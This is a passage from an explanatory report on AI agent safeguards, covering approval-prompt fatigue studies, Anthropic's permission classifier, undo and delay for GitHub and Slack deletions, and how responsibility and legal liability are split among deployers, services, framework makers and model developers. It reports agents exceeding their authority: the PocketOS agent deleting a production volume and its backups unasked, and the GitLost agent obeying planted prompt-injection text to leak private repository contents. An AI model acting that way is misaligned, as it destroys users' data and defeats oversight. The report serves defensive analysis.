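Hossain and colleagues found better results when reviewing requests was people's only task. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and tested four kinds of approval screen with 20 people each. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send `report.csv`. The request looks fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

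| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

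Seeing the exact arguments helped, but the approver couldn't tell from them where the contents of `report.csv` came from. In GitLost and the 2025 GitHub MCP demonstration, too, the agent made a permitted post containing something it had read elsewhere. A useful approval prompt for such a post would state that its text came from a private repository.

The difference between the last two screens is uncertain. After adjustment, stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious, and 12 decisions are too few to cause much fatigue. Anthropic's test is closer to a working day with an agent.

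Poor approval prompts also contribute to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

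Pull requests require fewer and larger decisions, but reviewers may tire of those too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share that approved the change rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human developers' pull requests in the same repositories fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone.

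Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure code quality. If the agents' code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. The study suggests that Copilot's pull-request rule may become less effective with use, but it doesn't show that more harmful code got through.

### An illustration: five prompts or five hundred

*Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, comparing a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. Anthropic's catch rates give a rough idea of the difference. The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the rate falls in a straight line from 17% at the first prompt to 5% at the fiftieth and then stays there:

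**catch rate at prompt n = 17% − 12% × (n − 1) / 49, up to n = 50**

It also assumes that a dangerous command is equally likely at any point in a session and that a careful decision takes 33 seconds, the median time for the most informative screen in Hossain and colleagues' study.

| Prompts per session | Caught, out of 100 dangerous commands | Time needed to read every prompt carefully |
|---|---|---|
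| 5 | About 17 | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 11 | 28 minutes |
| 100 | 8 | 55 minutes |
| 500 | About 6 | 4.6 hours |

Cutting the prompts from 500 to five triples the number of dangerous commands caught, but 83 of the 100 still get through. The benefit of fewer prompts may be larger than that, because a reviewer with five decisions can spend the 33 seconds on each, while nobody is likely to spend the four and a half hours a day that 500 would take. On the other hand, some of the decline in Anthropic's test may have come from differences between testers, because someone who approves everything without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner.

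### Replacing the reviewer with a model

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having the classifier do most of the reviewing. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers saw. It also blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and allowed only six that testers blocked.

The classifier does less well on mistakes that look like reasonable work. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as approval. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" as approval for a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In a separate test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' everyday use of Claude Code, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones,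 so it interrupts work far less than a prompt for every command would.

A model reviewer can also mistake text from another agent for a user's request, the labelling problem that He and colleagues exploited. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks tasks when one agent hands them to another, while it can still determine whether the user asked for them.

Auto mode is probably an improvement for anyone who would otherwise approve permission prompts without reading them or turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Auto mode is a weaker safeguard than a person who reads each request, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

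### Delay and undo

Undo lets people correct a mistake once its effect is obvious, whereas an approval prompt requires them to spot it beforehand from a line of text. A developer may approve deleting the wrong repository without thinking, but will probably realise when a colleague can't open it. Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, also gives people time to notice the mistake and reverse it.

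GitHub and Slack differ sharply in what they let a person recover:

| What the agent did | How to reverse it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a GitHub repository | The owner restores it in GitHub's settings | 90 days |
| Deleted the branch of a closed pull request | Click "Restore branch" on the pull request | None given |
| Force-pushed over other people's commits | Find the last good commit and restore from it | None given |
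| Archived a Slack channel | Unarchive it, which also restores the members | None given |
| Deleted a Slack message | Slack can't put it back, though some settings keep a copy | Depends on the settings |
| Deleted a Slack channel | Nothing | None |

A deleted GitHub repository can't always be restored immediately or in full. According to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, it may take up to an hour after deletion before the repository can be restored. Release attachments and team permissions don't come back, and restored issues lose their labels, so the labelling agent would have to label them again. If the repository belongs to a network of forks (linked copies), its owner can't restore it this way until the other repositories are deleted or detached. Customers on paid plans can ask GitHub Support for help.

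GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* covers the easiest way to recover a branch, but `checkout-v1` might never have had a pull request. In that case, or after a force-push, somebody has to identify the missing commits. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* explains how to list force-pushes and branch deletions and compare the code before and after. In *Recover commits deleted by force push*, a developer with no local copy of two lost commits reports that GitHub Support helped restore them, using a method that required knowing the last commit before the push. GitHub doesn't say how long these recoveries remain possible, so a deployer shouldn't assume that old commits will stay available.

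An agent that tidies up Slack should archive channels and have no permission to delete them, because only archiving is reversible. Slack's *Archive or delete a channel* says that archiving closes a channel but keeps its history, while deleting it permanently removes every message. Retention settings don't help after a deletion. Even a legal hold, which a company uses to preserve messages for a court case or investigation, doesn't save the contents of a deleted channel, according to Slack's *Create and manage legal holds*.

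Single messages are somewhat safer. People in the channel can't recover a deleted message, but Slack has a retention setting that tracks edits and deletions. Some settings also keep deleted files available through exports. Both kinds of setting have to be on before the agent makes its mistake.

Undo also depends on somebody noticing the deletion within the time limit and either having the right to restore the data or finding someone who does. The agent must not be able to skip the delay or delete the backup, as PocketOS's agent did with a single API call. A delay also keeps data that a company may have good reason to erase immediately, such as a customer's records after a deletion request.

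### Why undo can't recall a leak

Undo works for deletion because the service still has a copy, but it can't reverse a leak. If an agent publishes private code, making the repository private again doesn't delete the copies that other people have already downloaded.

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* shows how difficult even a partial clean-up is. After someone rewrites a repository's history to remove a file, the file may remain in clones and forks, in GitHub's cached pages, and in pull requests that refer to the old commits. A colleague with an old clone can accidentally restore the file with an ordinary push. The rewrite can also draw attention to the sensitive data, because anyone with an older clone can compare the two versions and see what was removed.

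Slack lets a person unsend a message within 15 seconds, but only on desktop and only if they haven't left the conversation, according to Slack's *Edit or delete messages*. The feature is meant for people who notice their own typing errors, and is unlikely to help when an agent posts a message at night. Neither unsending nor deleting a message affects someone who has already read it.

The delay has to come before publication for anything that leaves the company. Clinton suggests that an agent which uses web search results should only draft external emails, and a person should send them. The Slack agent that posts release news to customers could also draft its posts, but a person would then have to approve each one. GitHub's buffered writes also wait before publication, although automatic checks may release them without human approval.

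GitHub advises revoking or replacing a leaked token or password before trying to clean up the repository, because every copy of the old credential then becomes useless. There is no equivalent way to disable copies of a customer's billing records or a private README.

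## Who is responsible: framework, service, deployer or model developer

When an agent deletes a database or publishes private code, several parties could usually have prevented it. The service provider decided what the token could do, the framework's maker decided which calls needed approval, the deployer issued the token, and the model developer trained the model that made the call. "Responsible" can mean that a party should have prevented the damage or that it has to pay for it. These can be different parties, because a company can be badly at fault without being liable for the damage.

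### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider | The token, the request and the account's rights, but not the task | Which scopes exist, how deletion works, where it keeps backups |
| Framework maker | How its software works in general, but usually not a particular deployer's tools or data | Default settings, approval gates, how the software labels messages |
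| Deployer | The task, the value of the data and, if it looks, every token within the agent's reach | Which token the agent gets, which gates are on, whether a separate backup exists |
| Model developer | How the model behaves in tests, but not what a given token permits | How readily the model guesses, stops or obeys planted text |

The framework holds the whole conversation while it runs, but the company that wrote it often has no access to that conversation. The company also has to choose one set of defaults for thousands of deployers it knows nothing about.

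Each role can belong to a different company, or one company can have several. In the PocketOS case, Railway ran the service, Cursor made the framework, Anthropic developed the model, and PocketOS was the deployer. In GitLost, GitHub both ran the service and made the framework, so it could have fixed the problem in either place.

### What framework makers say

LangChain, which makes widely used software for building agents, tells developers to assume that a model may do anything its credentials allow, such as deleting data if its database login permits that. It recommends read-only credentials, sandboxes and several layers of protection, and suggests that developers consult their company's security team.

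LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows which security problems the company considers its responsibility. The company doesn't accept reports of attacks on third-party services, or of problems that affect its users but don't involve a vulnerability LangChain controls. It also usually rejects reports of prompt injection, unless the reporter shows that an attacker could exploit it. If an agent built with LangChain deleted a GitHub branch using a valid token, LangChain would probably not treat that as a flaw in its software.

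Microsoft calls agent security a "shared responsibility" between its Agent Framework and the developers who use it, but the developers' share is much larger. Microsoft supplies the components, and developers have to validate inputs, secure data flows and configure the tools. The framework doesn't manage authentication for the services an agent calls, so it won't detect an overly broad GitHub token. Microsoft also tells developers to treat the arguments a model supplies as untrusted and check them against a list of acceptable values. For the labelling agent, the deployer's own code would have to confirm that the repository is `acme/shop` before sending the request.

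OpenClaw publishes a list of what it does not count as vulnerabilities. The list includes attacks that rely only on prompt injection, unless they also get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. It also includes the default that lets agents run commands on the host machine without approval, which OpenClaw describes as "intentional UX" for a single trusted operator. Both exclusions are consistent with its advice that deployers should assume the model can be manipulated. In its view, most failures happen because somebody messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked.

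Noma took a different view of a similar event when it disclosed GitLost, which SiliconANGLE describes as a critical vulnerability. By OpenClaw's definition, GitLost might not be a vulnerability, because the agent used permissions that the deployer had given it. The label matters because companies fix vulnerabilities but leave "misconfigurations" to their customers.

OpenAI writes that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". It divides the work by who runs the agent. A company that runs an agent on its own infrastructure manages the credentials and access controls. If a provider runs the agent platform, the provider takes on more of the responsibility for security and for isolating customers from one another, and it has to protect any credentials the platform stores. The customer still decides which data the agent can reach, what authority to delegate and when to require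 approval.

These companies would all face higher costs if responsibility were divided differently, and a security guide or a bug-reporting policy doesn't settle legal liability. But their main argument is sound, because the framework maker usually can't know what the task requires.

### What GitHub and Slack leave to their customers

GitHub and Slack advise customers to limit an agent's access and provide tools for doing so, but leave it to customers to use them.

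A customer can follow this advice only as far as the available permissions allow. The labelling agent could close every issue even with the narrowest GitHub permission that covers its job.

Services have sometimes limited tokens themselves, without requiring customers to be more careful. GitHub, for example, made workflow tokens read-only by default in new repositories.

### Position one: the deployer chose the token

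Only the deployer can compare a token's permissions with what the task requires. The deployer also knows which data it can't do without. Railway, for example, could not have known that PocketOS lacked a recent backup elsewhere. The deployer also benefits from the agent's work.

GitLost supports this position better, because the agent could read the private repository only after its deployer gave it a broader token. A deployer who gives such a token to an agent that replies to strangers in public creates most of the danger.

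PocketOS had less choice, because Railway didn't offer a token for domains alone. Crane also writes that the company would never have stored the token if it had known that a token made for managing domains could delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when the token was created. But PocketOS is responsible for having no separate recent backup, because Railway had warned of the risk in its documentation.

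Even when the deployer is clearly at fault, assigning blame may not prevent the next accident. When GitHub gave workflows write access by default, nearly all of them kept it. Abdelwahab notes that many of Railway's newer users arrive through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than the platform was originally designed for. Some of them may never have created an API token by hand. A safeguard that depends on each of them understanding token permissions will fail regularly.

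### Position two: the service should limit tokens and delay deletion

A safeguard at the service covers every request, whether it comes from an agent, a framework or someone using a stolen token. Railway already let users review a batch of changes before any took effect, let administrators restrict access to the production environment, and delayed deletions made through its dashboard. The older API endpoint that PocketOS's agent used had no such delay. Railway evidently thought that a person might regret deleting a volume, so it's hard to see why it gave less protection when a program made the request.

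Crane makes four demands of service providers:

- A destructive action should require a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as an email or text message.
- Users should be able to restrict a token by operation, environment and resource.
- Backups should be stored away from the data they protect.
- The provider should publish how quickly it can recover lost data.

The best argument against requiring a person to confirm API requests is that APIs exist so that programs can act without waiting for one. Deployment scripts have long relied on the arrangement Abdelwahab describes, in which a program authenticates and requests a change, and the service makes it. A compulsory text message confirmation would break a nightly job that deletes temporary volumes, and the job's owner would soon look for a way around it.

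This is a good objection to compulsory confirmation, but it barely applies to delayed deletion, because a script can get its response immediately while the service keeps the data for another two days. Railway extended its delay to the API within days of the incident, which suggests the change was not very difficult. The main drawbacks are the extra storage and the delay for the occasional customer who needs data erased at once.

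Narrower tokens help only people who choose them, so the service should also make the narrow option the easy one.

This position is weaker for GitLost, which involved no deletion that the service could have delayed. Reading a private file and posting a comment are both ordinary requests that many agents need to make. If GitHub had been only the service provider, it would have seen two valid calls.

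### Position three: the framework should refuse unsafe defaults

Framework makers can object to strict defaults on the grounds that they don't know what their users are building. Microsoft gives this reason for setting no limit on how many requests an agent can make. Strict defaults also produce more approval prompts, and people approve nearly all of them.

If a framework's maker doesn't know what a deployer needs, it should make the stricter setting the default. A deployer who needs more can change it, and one who never opens the settings stays protected. A strict default doesn't have to be an approval prompt. GitHub Agentic Workflows, for example, sets a default limit of one comment.

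GitLost supports this position well, because GitHub's default let the agent read any repository its broader token covered. GitHub both made the framework and knew which repositories were private, so it could have kept private data out of public places from the start, as it apparently does now. A separate framework maker would have had to ask GitHub whether each repository was private.

Responsibility is less clear in the PocketOS case. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would alter or destroy a production environment. Crane also says a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite its user's instruction to run nothing. A customer can fairly expect an advertised guardrail to work. But if PocketOS had turned off Cursor's approval prompts, as The Daily WTF suspected, then the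 deployer disabled a safeguard that Cursor had on by default.

### Position four: the model should have stopped

Nobody asked PocketOS's agent to delete anything, and it had instructions not to guess. A careful employee who found the same token would have asked a colleague first. Only the model developer can improve an agent's judgement in every deployment at once, including those that manage tokens badly. Yang and colleagues' results with least privilege suggest that training can help.

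Trained models still make some bad choices, and nobody knows in advance which ones. LangChain warns that fine-tuning can reduce a model's mistakes but not eliminate them. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" in an example where text planted in a repository tells a coding agent to disable a security test. The choice of model made little difference in Wang and colleagues' tests, so a different model might well have deleted the volume too.

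If the model's later explanation is right, it also treated the volume as belonging to staging, and the API request contained nothing to correct that mistake.

In the post, Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", and leaves the model's share of responsibility for a later article.

An attacker can also keep rewording a planted instruction, as in GitLost, so a model that refuses 99 times out of 100 may only slow the attack. Model developers should keep improving that refusal rate, but framework developers, services and deployers shouldn't rely on it.

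### Weighing the positions

Each of the four parties could probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, so it is fairer to judge their responsibility by how easily each could have done so, given what it knew at the time.

By that test, Railway bears the largest share for PocketOS. It knew that deletion needed a delay, had already built one, and left it out of the API. PocketOS comes next, because it kept its only recent backups in the volume they were meant to protect. In GitLost, the deployer's extra token is the main cause, followed closely by GitHub's permissive default. The model developer comes last in both cases because the others already had reason to expect that the model might misbehave.

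Others could reasonably weigh this differently. Someone who thinks that businesses should read the documentation before storing production data would put PocketOS first.

### Official guidance

Official guidance for agents is still developing. OpenAI points readers to several sources, including the AI Agent Standards Initiative of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also published an analysis of the responses it received on AI agent security. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models and has a separate 2026 top ten for agents.

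Technical standards for how agents log in are at an even earlier stage. OpenAI cites a proposal on how agents should authenticate and get authorisation, but notes that it is an individual draft, not an adopted internet standard.

NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies and OWASP has no regulatory power, so their documents don't determine who must pay for damage. They may still matter in a dispute, because a deployer that gave an agent an unrestricted token would find it harder to call the result unforeseeable when the problem is on a well-known security list.

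### Who pays for lost data

When two businesses dispute who is liable, the first thing to check is usually their contract. Software contracts often cap the provider's liability or exclude liability for lost data. A deployer should find that clause before it gives an agent write access, and should keep its own backup if the cap is lower than the cost of losing the data. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but Railway later recovered the data, which presumably reduced any claim PocketOS had.

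The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without requiring the victim to prove negligence. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A large enough update could also bring an older product under the directive.

The Directive would do little for a company like PocketOS. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim compensation, and the Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the data "are not used for professional purposes". A leak like GitLost doesn't count as destruction or corruption, because the private file remained intact.

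The Directive's rule for data is stricter than its rule for other property. It excludes other property only if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, so it covers a laptop used for both work and family life. The exclusion for data omits the word "exclusively". If an agent wiped that laptop's files, the owner could probably claim for the family photos but not for the work documents, and a court might have to decide about files used for both.

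Suppose, then, that a person buys an agent to organise personal photos and it deletes them. Several parts of the Directive would help the buyer:

- A contract can't limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.
- If the buyer presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link, provided that the buyer shows it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut this.
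- If an outsider's planted instruction contributed to the damage, that does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Fault by the buyer may.

The law's recitals, which explain how to read it, state that warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe (Council of the European Union, 2024). The manufacturer of a consumer product could therefore not escape liability just by advising users to scope their tokens carefully. The recitals also state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

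The model developer could also be liable if a court treats the model as a defective component of the agent. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. It could argue, for example, that the model was reasonably safe and that the product's maker should have added an approval gate. If both are liable, European Union law allows the victim to recover the full amount from either company, and the two can then dispute how to split it.

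Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. The exemption would probably cover a hobbyist's agent framework, but it would not cover a company's commercial product built with that framework.

### Whether a user's permission is enough

A user may allow an agent to act in their account when the service doesn't want it there. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on this conflict so far. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

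Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won an order that barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon customers' accounts (Rijo 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the order out on 4 August.

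The ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court decided that the user was the person accessing Amazon, because the assistant is a tool and the law applies to people.

*Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether a different technical design would change the result. It also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Under the ruling, a user's permission can be enough to defeat a hacking claim against the agent's developer, but it doesn't override the service's terms.

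Contract claims can be expensive. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that copied data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law, but a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages for LinkedIn and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). A service provider that makes the same argument could find it harder, in other disputes, to say that preventing a mistaken deletion was entirely the customer's job.

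The case continues in the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. This could matter a great deal, because the ruling depended on what those servers did.

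That same weekend, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse keeps credentials in secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. That protection evidently doesn't satisfy a service provider that objects to the agent itself.

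An agent that uses a GitHub or Slack token differs from Comet in two ways. Its framework often runs on a company's server and contacts the service directly, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might not protect the framework's developer. But GitHub and Slack issue tokens specifically to let software act in an account, and they can revoke those tokens. They have therefore agreed to some automated access, so a dispute would more likely be about what the agent did with that access.

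In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. If a deployer gives a contractor's agent a token for every repository, the deployer may later struggle to argue that some of those repositories were off limits. No court appears to have decided this question for an agent's token.

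### Duties by party

In the table, "law" means a statute or ruling supports the duty, and "contract" means the duty depends on what the parties agreed. "Argued for" means companies, researchers or victims recommend the duty, but no case or law above clearly requires it.

| Party | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Give the agent no more access than the task needs | Argued for, by nearly everyone; a contract may require it |
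| Deployer | Keep a backup that the agent can't delete | Argued for |
| Deployer | Follow the service's terms on automated access | Contract; the Ninth Circuit left such terms enforceable |
| Service provider | Offer tokens limited to one operation or resource | Argued for |
| Service provider | Delay destructive API calls | Argued for; Railway now does it |
| Service provider | Compensate a business for lost data | Contract |
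| Framework maker | Start with restrictive defaults | Argued for; Microsoft and OpenClaw leave some important limits to the deployer |
| Maker of a consumer agent | Compensate a person whose private data a defective product destroys | Law in the EU, for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
| Maker of a consumer agent | Identify the agent to the services it visits | Disputed; Amazon demands it |
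| Model developer | Train the model to stop and ask before destructive actions | Argued for |
| Model developer | Share liability if the model is a defective component of a consumer product | Law in the EU, with a defence if the product's design was at fault |
| Any company that stores tokens for others | Protect them from theft and misuse | Argued for by OpenAI; details depend on the contract |
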